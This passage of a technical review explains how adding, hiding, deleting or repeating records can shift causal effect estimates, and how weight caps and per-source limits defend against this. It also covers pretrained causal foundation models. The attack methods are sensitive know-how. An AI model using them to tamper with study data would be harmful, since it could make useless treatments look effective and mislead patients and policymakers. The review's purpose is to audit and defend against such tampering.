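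An adversary may also move the estimate most by adding fewer records than the budget allows. Once the remaining gains are smaller than the movement already achieved, each further record dilutes the effect of the earlier ones. The audit therefore reports the largest movement achievable with any number of records up to the budget.

From this curve Kim derives a *decision-instability budget*, the smallest number of added records that would move the estimate past a threshold the analyst chose in advance. If the estimate is positive and the threshold is zero, the budget is the number of records needed to reverse the sign. An analyst concerned with significance can instead calculate how many records would bring the lower end of the 95% interval down to zero, with the standard error held at its original value. The last column of the table above gives budgets for a threshold of 0.5, if the catalog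 has enough records of each type.

#### Total influence

The fixed-model calculation ignores refitting. To include it, Kim adds a second term to each record's gain and calls the sum the record's total influence:

total influence = (φ − ψ̂) + q·H⁻¹·U

U measures how strongly the new record influences the coefficients of the nuisance models. H measures how tightly the existing data constrain those coefficients, so H⁻¹U gives the direction and size of their shift. The vector q gives the change in the average of φ for a small change in each coefficient. The total divided by n + 1 is the predicted change in the refitted estimate when one record is added.

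The second term can reverse the ranking of candidates. Refitting may offset much of a record's large direct gain, while a record with a modest direct gain may shift a coefficient that the data barely determine and so change the predictions for hundreds of other patients. Kim tested 337 single additions across 20 simulated files, refitting the models each time. The fixed-model prediction had a correlation of 0.990 with the actual movement. Using total influence raised the correlation to 0.999 and cut the typical error by 30%.

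It is a derivative, though, so it is accurate only for small changes. When more records can be added, Kim uses it to select them, then refits both models on the enlarged file and reports how far the estimate moved. An adversary could achieve this movement, but a larger one may be possible.

### How far the estimates moved

Kim's main simulations used files of 1,500 records with eight patient characteristics and a true effect of 0.5, so a 1% budget meant 15 added records. Each cell of the table gives the median drop in the estimated effect over 60 files, with both models refitted.

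| | Good overlap | Moderate overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nuisance models correct | 0.113 | 0.413 | 1.761 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.168 | 0.578 | 2.477 |
| Propensity model wrong | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.736 |
| Random additions, both models correct | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

With moderate overlap, 15 records remove most of the effect. With poor overlap, an estimate of 0.5 would become about −1.26. Kim aimed these attacks at a real effect, but the same movement formula applies to raising an estimate, which would make a useless treatment appear beneficial. The random additions also had plausible outcomes, so plausibility alone does not determine whether a record is harmful. The attack was weaker when the propensity model was wrong, but that would be a poor reason to prefer a wrong model. The attack probably weakened because the model left out an interaction between two characteristics,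 which would make its propensities less extreme and its weights smaller.

Spreading the false records mattered in the simulations, as it did in the counting example. With moderate overlap and a budget of 0.5%, copies of the single worst record moved the estimate by 0.368, and records with different characteristics moved it by 0.352. At 5%, the copies moved it by only 0.247, while the varied records moved it by 0.507. A check for duplicates would therefore miss the more damaging attack. At the same 5% budget, the calculation with fixed models gave a movement of 2.248, more than four times the actual movement after refitting.

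The pattern held in a benchmark from the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC), which combines real patient characteristics with simulated treatments and outcomes. Kim used ten versions of it, each with 4,802 records and 79 variables. The median downward movement was 0.263 at a budget of 0.5%, 0.415 at 1% and 0.647 at 2%. At 2%, unlimited copies of one record moved the estimate by 0.242, and random additions again barely moved it.

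#### The smoking data

Kim also audited a study of real people, a national health survey that followed 1,566 American smokers, some of whom quit. Researchers often use the data to teach causal inference. Kim estimated with AIPW that quitting caused a weight gain of 3.40 kg (standard error 0.44 kg). Adding 16 records, 1% of the file, could lower this estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg, roughly three standard errors either way. To lower a plain average by 1.34 kg, 16 added values would each have to be about 133 kg below it. The added records had outcomes within the ordinary range for quitters or continuing smokers, and the weights and refitted models accounted for the rest of the shift.

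Adding about 31 records (a 2% budget) lowered the estimate by 2.02 kg, and adding about 78 (a 5% budget) lowered it to about 0.04 kg, still positive. The lower end of the original 95% interval was about 2.5 kg, so on these figures the finding would lose statistical significance somewhere between those two budgets.

This is one of the sturdier results in the field by ordinary standards. Karim (2026), in *Three Routes to One Answer*, analysed the same 1,566 people with six doubly robust estimators and got estimates between 3.32 and 3.39 kg. Single runs of five software implementations extended the range only to 3.49 kg. Overlap was also good, with estimated propensities from 0.044 to 0.759. But a quitter with a propensity of 0.044 has an inverse-probability weight of about 23, so a deliberately chosen record can still move the estimate a lot. Adding sixteen records moved Kim's estimate about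 19 times as far as the spread among Karim's six estimators, which all used the same file.

### Capping the weights

The weights cause much of the movement in the estimate, so one remedy is to cap them. With a cap of M, the analyst uses the smaller of 1/e(X) and M. In the example with ten added patients at a propensity of 0.02, a cap of 10 reduces the movement from 1.49 to 0.30 if the models stay fixed.

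Kim tested caps against a 2% budget, choosing the worst records separately for each cap. The table gives the root mean squared error (a typical distance from the true effect) under poor overlap.

| Cap on the weights | Error under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1.369 |
| 20 | 0.576 |
| 10 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 0.266 |
| 3 | 0.225 |

The tightest cap cut the error by 84% and also slightly reduced the error on clean data, from 0.070 to 0.062. Kim warns that the improvement on clean data may not carry over, because the outcome model in these simulations was correct, so the correction term had nothing to correct. When the outcome model is wrong, a cap of 10 applies only a fifth of the needed correction for patients with a propensity of 0.02, leaving four fifths of the model's error in the estimate.

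On the smoking data, a cap of five barely changed the estimate, from 3.40 to 3.42 kg. The cap reduced the effect of adding 16 records, but they could still lower the estimate by 1.12 kg or raise it by 1.21 kg.

Many analysts already limit propensities for other reasons, but often too loosely to help here. Karim kept them between 0.025 and 0.975, which caps the weights at 40, and in the smoking data no propensity fell outside that range. In a job-training dataset with very poor overlap, the same rule changed 2,093 of 2,675 propensities in one run, and the estimates still varied widely. Cross-fitted AIPW put the effect of training at −$1,284 a year, with an interval entirely below zero. A related estimator, which adjusts the outcome model instead of adding a correction, gave −$5,186. Dropping everyone with a propensity below 0.05 or above 0.95 left 423 people and gave an estimate of +$484,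 but for a different population.

*Outlier-Resistant Estimators for Average Treatment Effect in Causal Inference* proposes versions of the inverse-probability and doubly robust estimators that give very little weight to records with outlying outcomes. These versions perform better under heavy contamination than ones based on medians, but they would do little against records from Kim's catalog, whose outcomes also occur in real patients.

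### Limiting what each source can add

A data network can also limit how many records any one source contributes. Kim simulated 40 networks of eight sites. Each site had 20 contributors who had each supplied ten records, and the adversary could add up to 80 records, or 5% of the existing total. The loosest policy allowed one record per patient profile. The others added a limit of 32 new records for the whole network, then four per site, then one per contributor.

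| Policy | Movement, models fixed | Movement, models refitted | Largest site's share of added records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per profile | 4.47 | 0.605 | 37% |
| Plus 32 for the network | 2.62 | 0.578 | 20% |
| Plus four per site | 1.84 | 0.558 | 12.5% |
| Plus one per contributor | 1.79 | 0.552 | 12.5% |

With the models fixed, the full set of limits cut the movement in the estimated effect by 60%. After refitting, the limits cut it by only 9%, even though the adversary could place 32 records instead of 80. The first few dozen records had evidently caused most of the movement. The limits did change how an attack would have to be organised. Under the loosest policy, one contributor could supply five of the chosen records, while under the strictest, the adversary would need 32 different contributors spread over all eight sites.

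That obstacle is only as strong as the identity checks, and Kim's simulation assumes that every contributor is authenticated. Online research often lacks such checks. The scoping review *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* describes people who take the same study several times, some for the extra payment and some out of curiosity about where other answers would lead. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* cites a 2025 review in which 18 of 23 health studies that recruited online reported fraudulent responses. Most of these respondents presumably want the money and don't care about the estimate, so their records should affect it more like Kim's random additions than like the chosen ones, unless payment or eligibility depends on the treatment or outcome they report.

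### A guarantee too loose to use

The movements after refitting come from attacks that Kim tried, and a cleverer adversary might do better. Kim therefore also derives an upper limit that no set of k catalog records can exceed, provided the weights are capped. It adds an allowance for refitting to the exact result for fixed models:

largest movement ≤ fixed-model movement + [k/(n + k)] · L·B/λ

B is the largest influence that any record in the catalog has on the nuisance models, L is the greatest sensitivity of any record's φ to a change in those models' coefficients, and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty on the coefficients. If the limit is smaller than the distance from the estimate to the analyst's line, no attack within the budget can move the estimate across the line. If the limit is larger, a successful attack may or may not exist.

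The limit held in all 750 of Kim's tests, but it was far larger than the real movement. Even in the most favourable setting, the median ratio of the two was about 10,900, so for a real movement of 0.1 the limit would be around 1,090. Part of the excess comes from dividing by the penalty λ, which was 0.01 in the simulations and so multiplied the allowance by 100. The formula also uses the worst value of every quantity at once. In its present form the guarantee could not certify any realistic estimate as safe, and Kim recommends comparing caps by total influence instead. Across 18 combinations of overlap and cap, a score based on total influence ranked the errors under attack almost correctly (rank correlation 0.95).

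### Flexible learners are not covered

The exact calculation for fixed models uses only their predictions, so it would apply equally to a forest or a neural network. Everything that involves refitting applies to fewer kinds of model. Kim used a ridge-penalised logistic regression for treatment and ridge-penalised linear regressions for the outcome. Total influence requires a model that changes smoothly when one record is added, which rules out decision trees. Kim offers no theory for flexible cross-fitted learners, which many analysts now use.

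Flexible learners may not be safer. Karim explains that double machine learning, the best-known cross-fitted method, is for this purpose cross-fitted AIPW, so it still uses inverse weights and a single added record keeps its full residual. If several similar records were in different folds, the models would still learn from some of them when predicting the others. In a study of 5,735 critically ill patients, Karim found that the typical residual of a flexible outcome model was 0.30 when the patient was in the model's training data and 0.42 when the patient was not. The average correction doubled from 0.007 to 0.014. No one had attacked those data, but they show how much a flexible model can shrink residuals in training and how much of that shrinkage cross-fitting reverses.

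There is also a little evidence on contaminated data. Uehara (2026), in *SHIFT*, used simulated data with extreme outcomes mixed in to estimate how the average outcome varies with dose. A doubly robust method did well on clean data but much worse on contaminated data, because its formula amplified the outliers. In one test, linear nuisance models beat gradient-boosted trees, a popular flexible method, by 60% in root mean squared error. That test used three random seeds on one type of curve, and Uehara notes that the advantage depends on how the data are generated. The contamination was also not designed to move an effect, so it remains open how far a deliberate attack could shift an estimate from a cross-fitted forest or network.

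### Vulnerability is not evidence of tampering

Kim's audit measures how far added records could move an estimate. It does not test whether anybody has added any, so the smoking result gives no reason to suspect that survey. The audit does not cover replaced records or interference with the data cleaning, and audits that remove records measure something different. The result also depends on the catalog, which Kim builds from the characteristics of patients already in the file. An adversary who invents a new kind of patient might move the estimate further.

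A reassuring audit also does not show that the file is accurate, because the calculation starts from the records the analyst already has. On the hospital network's faulty file, the audit would start from the false estimate of a five-percentage-point reduction and calculate how many added records would change that estimate.

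## How hiding, deleting or repeating true records changes the answer

Kim's adversary has to get invented patients into the file. A data network could make that very difficult by having every laboratory and ward sign its records cryptographically, so that anyone can check who produced a record and whether it has changed since. *Deception by Omission* starts from this situation, in which an attacker can neither add nor alter records because forging a signature is practically impossible.

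The attacker can still leave data out, because a signature shows that its own record is genuine but not whether other records are missing. If each value has its own signature, the attacker can blank one value and the others remain valid. If one signature covers a whole row, the attacker can delete the row. To notice the omission, an analyst needs information from outside the file, such as a count of admissions. Even a correct count does not show whether someone removed a missing blood pressure reading or nobody took it.

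### Why the reason for a blank matters

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. Values are *missing completely at random* if the chance that they are missing is unrelated to the patient, as when a laboratory drops a tray of samples. They are *missing at random* if that chance depends only on data the analyst still has. For example, a hospital might measure blood pressure less often in young patients but record everyone's age. Values are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the missing values themselves, as when people with severe depression skip the question about depression.

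Most standard remedies need one of the first two conditions. *Exploiting the Data Gap* cites a handbook's estimate that 99% of analysts who fill in missing values assume, directly or indirectly, that the values are missing at random.

The simplest way to handle blanks is complete-case analysis, which drops every row that has one. The table shows its effect on the 100 severely ill patients who took the drug in the hospital example, before any export fault.

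| Whose outcome is blank | Deaths left | Survivors left | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Ten patients, chosen at random | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Ten of the patients who died | 10 | 80 | 11% |

Dropping rows has the same effect as weighting each patient by their chance of having a complete row. With random blanks, everyone's weight is 0.9 and the mortality rate changes only by chance. In the last row of the table, the weight is 0.5 for patients who died and 1 for survivors.

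Complete-case analysis would go wrong in the same way if all the outcomes were present but the ten patients who died lacked blood pressure readings. That case is easier to repair because the deaths are still in the file, so an analyst can include the ten patients in the analysis by filling in their readings.

Filling in blanks can also distort the answer. Mean imputation replaces each blank with the average of the visible values in that column. Suppose the hospital file codes mild illness as 0 and severe illness as 1, some codes are missing, and the visible ones average 0.5. Every patient without a code is then recorded as 0.5. An analyst who compares patients with the same recorded severity will compare these patients with one another, although some are mildly ill and others severely ill, so the comparison within that group no longer adjusts for severity.

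| Severity codes hidden | Apparent effect among filled-in patients | Estimated ATE |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| 200 at random | −9.6 points | −1.9 points |
| 100 mildly ill on the drug, 100 severely ill not on it | −16 points | −3.2 points |
| 20 mildly ill survivors on the drug, 20 severely ill patients not on it who died | −100 points | −1.9 points |

Even random blanks produce a false effect here, because the patients whose blanks were filled in show the same 9.6-point gap as the unadjusted data. An attacker who also looks at outcomes needs only 40 blanks to produce the effect of 200 random ones. Those 40 blanks would have a larger effect if they didn't also remove 20 deaths from the untreated, severely ill group. Removing those deaths makes the drug look harmful in that group, which cancels about half of the false benefit.

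Better estimators exist for confounders that are missing not at random, but they need an extra assumption. Li (2025) explains in *Efficient and Doubly Robust Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* that without one, the data no longer determine the causal effect. Li assumes that among patients with the same treatment and confounders, whether a confounder's value is missing may depend on that value but not on the outcome. The 40 blanks in the table violate this assumption.

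The theory of deliberate omission is also at an early stage. In *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) studied an adversary who inspects the data and then deletes up to a fixed share of the values in each column. They describe even linear regression as poorly understood in this setting. With complete, accurate data, the error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, but with this kind of deletion some error remains however large the sample.

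### How an attacker can choose the blanks

A file with N rows and d columns has 2^(N×d) possible patterns of blanks, far too many to try. In *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2026) instead use a program that gives each record a probability of losing a value and then adjusts those probabilities.

The calculation has two levels. The lower level simulates the analyst: given the current chances, which model would the analyst end up with after dropping or filling in the blanks? The upper level scores the result from the attacker's point of view, and a lower score is better:

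score = distance from the answer the attacker wants + λ × expected share of values hidden

The program changes the chances slightly in the direction that lowers the score, simulates the analyst again, and repeats. A larger λ produces fewer blanks but a result less close to the target. If the analyst uses complete-case analysis, the simulation weights each record by its chance of being complete, as in the first table above. If the analyst uses mean imputation, the simulation must also update the average, because hiding high values lowers the average used to fill the blanks.

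Koyuncu and colleagues first used the method to make real associations disappear. In each of four public datasets, they picked a variable with a highly significant coefficient and tried to raise its average p-value above 0.05. The attack always succeeded when they correctly assumed how the analyst would handle missing data, while hiding the same number of values at random never worked. Most of the attacks hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the chosen column, although one on California house prices needed 40.2%.

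An analyst might notice little sign of tampering in the wine data. The task is to predict from a wine's chemistry whether tasters rated it above 5. Alcohol content is one of the best predictors, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴³ in the complete data. In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, an earlier version of the same work, hiding 5.5% of the alcohol values and filling them with the mean raised the average p-value to 0.81. But accuracy on complete test records was 72.1%, the same as with random blanks. Other variables evidently made up for the loss of alcohol. The damage was easier to notice in the housing data, where the error on complete test records rose from 0.42 to 0.59 on a normalised scale.

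These were ordinary regressions, not causal studies, and the attacks concealed an association instead of creating one. But analysts sometimes drop a variable from a causal model because it seems irrelevant. If the hospital's analyst dropped severity for that reason, the drug's false 9.6-point benefit would reappear.

### Reversing the effect of birth weight

Koyuncu and colleagues also attacked an ATE directly, using records of 11,400 pairs of twins who weighed less than 2 kg at birth. The heavier twin in each pair counts as treated and the lighter as untreated, and the outcome is death in infancy. Because the data include both twins, they come close to showing both potential outcomes, which is very rare. Mortality was 16.08% among the heavier twins and 17.69% among the lighter, so the true ATE is −1.61 percentage points.

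To imitate an ordinary study, the researchers kept one randomly chosen twin from each pair and fit the models on half of the resulting file. The attacker wanted an estimate of +10 points, which would mean that heavier babies die much more often. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, warns that blanks in the treatment or outcome column can bias an ATE. The attacker left both columns alone, and the only blanks were in two of the 30 covariates, the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain.

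Hiding the pregnancy length of heavier twins who were born very early and died could push the estimate upwards. Mean imputation would then fill in the average pregnancy length, and a model would have to attribute their deaths to something else, such as their weight.

The attacker chose which values to hide by optimizing against a logistic regression with mean imputation. The analyst then used mean imputation with one of four other estimators. "Access" in the table is the share of rows in which the attacker could hide values. Each cell gives the average estimate over five trials, in percentage points, followed by the estimate when the same share of values was missing at random.

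| | 100% access | 75% access | 50% access | 25% access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet | 10.52 / −1.00 | 8.49 / −0.38 | 7.26 / 0.04 | 1.62 / −0.42 |
| T-Net | 10.42 / −2.60 | 7.44 / −1.72 | 3.67 / −4.70 | −1.50 / −3.98 |
| Linear regression | 9.86 / −1.45 | 10.10 / −1.56 | 6.29 / −1.65 | 2.26 / −1.33 |
| Causal forest | 7.65 / −1.44 | 3.32 / −1.45 | 3.01 / −1.30 | 1.54 / −1.25 |
| Values missing in the two covariates | 7.2% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

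With full access, about 7% of the values in two columns were enough to turn a small benefit into a large harm. The estimates cluster near 10 because the attacker targeted that value, so they don't measure the most damage possible.

The missing shares in the last row are averages over the whole file. At 50% access, 24.3% of all values were missing, so the attacker hid nearly half of the values in the rows they controlled. At 25% access, they hid exactly half. An analyst who counted blanks separately for each source would see that half the values in two columns were missing from one supplier's data and none from the others'. At 100% access, the analyst would have no clean source for comparison, and 7.2% is an unremarkable amount of missing data.

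The 11-point gap between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates was another possible warning sign. If the choice of twin really was random, birth weight had no systematic relation to the covariates, and the file was effectively a randomised trial. Subtracting one death rate from the other would then have given about −1.6 points, apart from chance, however many covariate values were missing. The attack worked only because the analyst adjusted for columns that the attacker had damaged. Such a gap should worry anyone analysing a trial, but it would look normal in an observational study, where adjustment is expected to change the answer.

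### What the attack shows about flexible models

With full access, the attacker moved both neural networks' estimates as far as linear regression's, even though neither network resembles the logistic regression the attacker practiced on. So an attacker doesn't need to know which estimator the analyst will choose. Agreement between models didn't protect the analyst either. At full access, three of the four estimates were within 0.7 points of one another, and all three were wrong by more than 11 points.

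The causal forest's estimate moved least at most levels of access. Compared with its estimate under random blanks, it moved by 9.1, 4.8 and 4.3 points at 100%, 75% and 50% access, while the other three methods moved by at least 11.3, 8.9 and 7.2 points. The forest still got the sign wrong at every level of access. Perhaps it moved less because all the babies with filled-in values have the same value in a column, so a tree can separate them from the rest, whereas a regression coefficient applies to everyone. But nobody tuned an attack against the forest, and one designed for it might move its estimate more.

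At 25% access the ranking changes. TARNet moved least, by 2.0 points, but its estimates varied by about that much from trial to trial, so the attack may have had little effect on it. The attack raised T-Net's estimate by about 2.5 points, from −3.98 with random blanks to −1.50. That is close to the true value of −1.61, but only because the shift happened to cancel an existing error. T-Net was unreliable on these data even without an attacker, so its results are a poor guide to what omission does.

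### How far better imputation helped

Mean imputation is crude, and many analysts prefer multiple imputation. It predicts each missing value from the patient's other values, adds some random variation, and repeats this to produce several completed files. The analyst fits the model to each file and pools the results, so the final interval allows for uncertainty about the missing values. A popular version is MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations), which fills in the incomplete columns one at a time.

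MICE was the most resistant remedy in the tests on regression coefficients. Against attacks designed for complete-case analysis, it kept the chosen variable significant in the wine data (average p = 0.003) and in the housing data. It failed in the other two datasets, credit risk and diabetes, where the average p-values rose to 0.70 and 0.61.

Judging the two successes by significance alone makes them look better than they were. Koyuncu and colleagues also measured the distance between the analyst's coefficients and the attacker's target. In the housing data, it was 1.16 with random blanks and 0.27 under attack. In the wine data, it fell from 0.68 to 0.20. The attacker had therefore moved the coefficients most of the way to the target, even though the p-value still crossed the usual significance threshold.

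In the Twins data, the attack tuned for mean imputation still inflated the average treatment effect (ATE) when the analyst used multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE). It also inflated the ATE when the causal forest was given the missing values directly and learned, within each tree, which branch patients with a missing value should follow.

None of these experiments fully tested multiple imputation. The coefficient experiments used a single completed file from MICE, and *Exploiting the Data Gap* acknowledges that pooling several could weaken the attacks. How much it would help is unclear. Multiple imputation fills in every file from the same visible values, so if an attacker chose those values to mislead, the files will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Methods that model why values are missing might resist better, but they depend on assumptions like Li's, which an attacker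 can break. According to Koyuncu and colleagues, no one has yet designed a defence against these attacks, and data valuation, a defence borrowed from work on inserted records, gave mixed results.

### Removing a link from a causal graph

*Deception by Omission*, an earlier paper by the same group, is about causal discovery, the learning of causal graphs from data. The attacker picks a real link and tries to keep it out of the learned graph.

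The theoretical version of the attack begins with a false model that lacks the link but otherwise stays as close as possible to the true one, so that an auditor with independent data would find it plausible. The attacker then leaves the values of the linked variables visible with a probability proportional to

p_false(x) / p_true(x)

where the two terms are the probabilities of those values under the false and true models. Combinations that would be common in the false world mostly stay, and combinations that would be rare there mostly disappear. If the rest of the graph is the same in both models, the visible values follow exactly the distribution that the false model would produce. An analyst who assumes that values are missing at random, and looks for the graph that makes the visible data most probable, then has no reason to prefer the true one. This is the problem of two worlds and one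 file again, except that here every recorded value is correct.

The attacker has to hide a lot of data when the two models are far apart. In a simulation with six variables and 50,000 records, the attacker blanked 70% of the values in two columns just to weaken a link from 0.40 to 0.25, which was enough because one of the learning algorithms discards links below 0.3. The attack always worked against MissDAG, an algorithm designed for incomplete data, but so many values were missing that blanking them at random often removed the link too. The attack almost always failed against the PC algorithm, which builds a graph from tests of whether variables are independent.

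A second version, which uses a neural network to learn which values to hide, did better. In a simulation with three variables and 1,000 records, it hid 40% of the values in two columns. The chosen link disappeared in all 50 trials for every learning algorithm tested, including PC, and the rest of the graph stayed intact. Hiding values at random never removed the link.

The researchers also used measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells, a standard test dataset for causal discovery with 853 records. They targeted a link from the enzyme PLC to the membrane lipid PIP2, which an algorithm had correctly found in the complete data, and hid 51% of the values in three columns (13.9% of the whole file). With MissDAG, the link vanished in 70% to 95% of trials, depending on the algorithm's starting point, compared with 15% to 50% when the blanks were random. With mean imputation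 followed by a different algorithm, it vanished in 100% of trials, compared with 45% for random blanks. A version of PC for missing data missed the link every time, whether the blanks were targeted or random, so that algorithm probably never finds it. The graph learned from the complete data was itself unreliable, since it differed from the accepted graph by 12 links.

A missing link can affect estimates for variables other than the two it joins, because analysts use causal graphs to decide what to adjust for. In the hospital example, mortality may be lower among patients on the drug because the drug works or because doctors gave it to patients who were less ill. The second explanation requires links from severity to treatment and from severity to death. If an attacker hides enough severity codes to remove the link from severity to death, severity no longer counts as a confounder, and an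 analyst who follows the graph will not adjust for it. The unadjusted gap of 9.6 points then becomes the estimated effect of the drug, with apparent support from the graph, even though the attacker changed no values for the drug. *Deception by Omission* tested only the removal of links and did not estimate effects from the damaged graphs, so how often such an attack would also distort the estimated effect is unknown.

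### Deleting and repeating whole records

Deleting or repeating whole rows leaves no blanks at all. Carreau and colleagues studied this in Bayesian analysis, where the analyst starts with a prior distribution that describes the plausible values of an effect and combines it with the data to get an updated one, the posterior. Each record multiplies the prior by the probability of that record. The attacker gives record i a whole-number weight wᵢ, which becomes its exponent:

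posterior ∝ prior × p(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × p(x₂ | θ)^w₂ × …

Here θ is the quantity of interest, such as a treatment effect. A weight of 0 deletes a record, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 repeats it. The attacker specifies the posterior they want the analyst to reach, and a program searches for weights that produce a posterior close to it within a fixed number of changes.

The most striking example is a randomised trial of small loans to 16,560 businesses in Mexico. In the original data, the mean estimate of the loans' effect on profit was −4.71, with a 95% interval that just included zero. Twenty deletions and repetitions, equal to 0.12% of the file, changed the mean to 6.28 and the interval to 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who had seen no reason to expand the programme would now see evidence that it raises profits.

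The 20 records must have been extreme to move the estimate by about 11 units. If the two groups were roughly equal in size, these records must have been about 4,500 units from their group's average profit. A few businesses had enormous gains or losses, and the model assumed a normal distribution, which lets extreme values strongly affect the estimate. The attack also changed the estimated spread of profits considerably, and an analyst with an earlier copy of the data could notice that change.

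Other attacks had fewer side effects. In data on 404 Boston houses, changing about 7% of the records cut the estimated effect of an extra room on price from 3.2 to 0.8, while the coefficient for a house's age hardly moved. The attack mostly deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. It targeted similar records when the analyst used a different prior, so an attacker with plenty of data may not need to know what the analyst believed beforehand.

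When an outcome is rare, deletion can take far fewer changes than repetition. Deleting ten records lowered the recorded mortality among the severely ill on the drug from 20% to 11%. Reaching the same rate by repetition would require adding a second copy of all 80 survivors' records.

Removing duplicates to defend against repetition can also delete genuine records. The simplified hospital file lists only severity, treatment and survival for its 1,000 patients, so it contains just eight different rows, and removing every duplicate would leave eight patients. Unique patient numbers would solve that problem, but the attacker could still switch to deletion alone, which Carreau and colleagues consider far harder to detect.

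## Pretrained models that read the dataset as they answer

The estimators described so far all learn from the analyst's own dataset, but developers train a prior-data fitted network (PFN) beforehand, on simulated tables. The analyst then gives the PFN a real dataset as input, much as one gives a chatbot a document. The labelled rows in that input are its context. The PFN produces its answer in a single pass, without changing its parameters.

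*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary model learns a function f that turns a patient's characteristics into a prediction, while a PFN learns a function g that turns a whole dataset D into such a function. The best-known PFN, TabPFN, learned from millions of simulated tables, each with a randomly chosen causal structure, and takes about a second to read 10,000 rows with ten predictors. TabPFN was the pretrained network that missed the true effect by less than 2% in the simulation by Weckstein and colleagues.

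In each round of training, a program draws a simulated world φ, generates a table D from it, and hides the outcome y of one row with characteristics x. The penalty is −log q(y | x, D), where q is the probability that the network gave to the hidden outcome. Over many rounds this pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

The formula averages the predictions from all the simulated worlds, giving more weight to those more likely to produce the table. The mix of worlds that the developers simulate is the network's prior.

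### Causal foundation models

A causal foundation model is a PFN that learns to answer causal questions. The program again simulates a world and gives the network an ordinary table, with one treatment and one outcome per unit. The network then predicts what would have happened under a treatment that the program chooses. The correct answer is available because the program can rerun the simulation with that treatment, which is impossible with real patients.

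Stith and colleagues compared the first three openly available models, which differ mainly in the simulated worlds they were trained on. CausalPFN learned only from worlds that satisfy ignorability and overlap. Do-PFN also learned from worlds with hidden confounders, where even unlimited data would leave the effect uncertain. CausalFM has separate versions for three settings, two of which allow hidden confounding but require other helpful structure. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), who designed CausalFM, report in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that it performs competitively with estimators trained specifically for each dataset.

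Stith and colleagues used a benchmark that combines the real characteristics of people in a job-training study with simulated earnings, so the true effect is known. The table gives the error in the estimated average effect, as a share of the true effect, for two versions of the data.

| | 16,177 people | 2,675 people | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
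| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate tuned models for treated and untreated | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 15% | 8% | not given |

CausalPFN came close to the conventional methods in a fraction of the time. Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank the estimated effect almost to zero, an error that would hide a real effect rather than invent one. According to *Use What You Know* (2026), CausalPFN also had an advantage because its simulated training data and this benchmark generate treatments and outcomes in nearly the same way.

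Mourao and colleagues tested CausalPFN in a less familiar setting, using patients simulated from two real clinical datasets. In one scenario with 200 patients, the treatment lowered the risk of pancreatitis by 6.2 percentage points. CausalPFN's estimate was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 5.9 for an unadjusted comparison and 0.5 for weighting with a simple logistic regression. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 76% of the time. Stith and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Mourao's team first ran CausalPFN's calibration step, which might have widened the intervals.

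### Two ways for a false answer to get in

The records in both of those tests were accurate, so corruption did not cause the errors. A PFN can give a false answer because of the rows in its context or the simulated worlds used in its pretraining. False rows in the context are corrupted data, like the hospital's faulty export. When the simulated worlds are unsuitable, it is usually because the developers unintentionally simulated a different kind of world from the one that produced the analyst's data. Somebody could slant the simulated worlds on purpose before releasing a model, but the work on pretraining priors described here concerns mismatch without an attacker.

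The prior matters most when the data are ambiguous. Suppose an accurate file shows the unadjusted 9.6-point gap in mortality from the hospital example, but is too small to reveal how much of the gap is due to the drug and how much to severity. If drug effects and confounding in the simulated worlds are both typically about 5 points, the Bayesian answer splits the gap evenly and credits the drug with 4.8 points. If confounding is typically only 1 point instead, the answer for the same file credits the drug with 9.2 points.

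Current models have something like this second prior. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) drew 512 datasets from the kinds of worlds used to train TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM. For each dataset, they subtracted the plain difference between treated and untreated units from the true ATE. The result measures confounding by recorded characteristics, and it clustered around zero for all three models. This is probably because a program that draws the treatment and outcome rules at random rarely makes both depend strongly on the same characteristics, whereas in the hospital example both depend on severity.

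This could explain why CausalPFN's error in the pancreatitis scenario was in the same direction as the unadjusted comparison's error and half as large, although Mourao and colleagues did not test that explanation. More data can reduce this kind of bias, but not the bias from a constant share of false rows. However, Melnychuk and colleagues show that the bias may shrink more slowly than the interval narrows, so a large dataset can still produce a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

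Their remedy adds AIPW's correction terms to the network's estimate. In theory, and approximately in their experiments, the corrected estimate and its uncertainty come to match AIPW's as the data grow. With more than about 5,000 training records, however, one measure of the remaining error began to rise again, apparently because TabPFN estimates propensities near 0 or 1 poorly. The correction also reintroduces inverse-propensity weights, which gave a few chosen records so much influence in the audit by Kim. Correcting for a mismatched prior may therefore make the estimate more sensitive to false rows.

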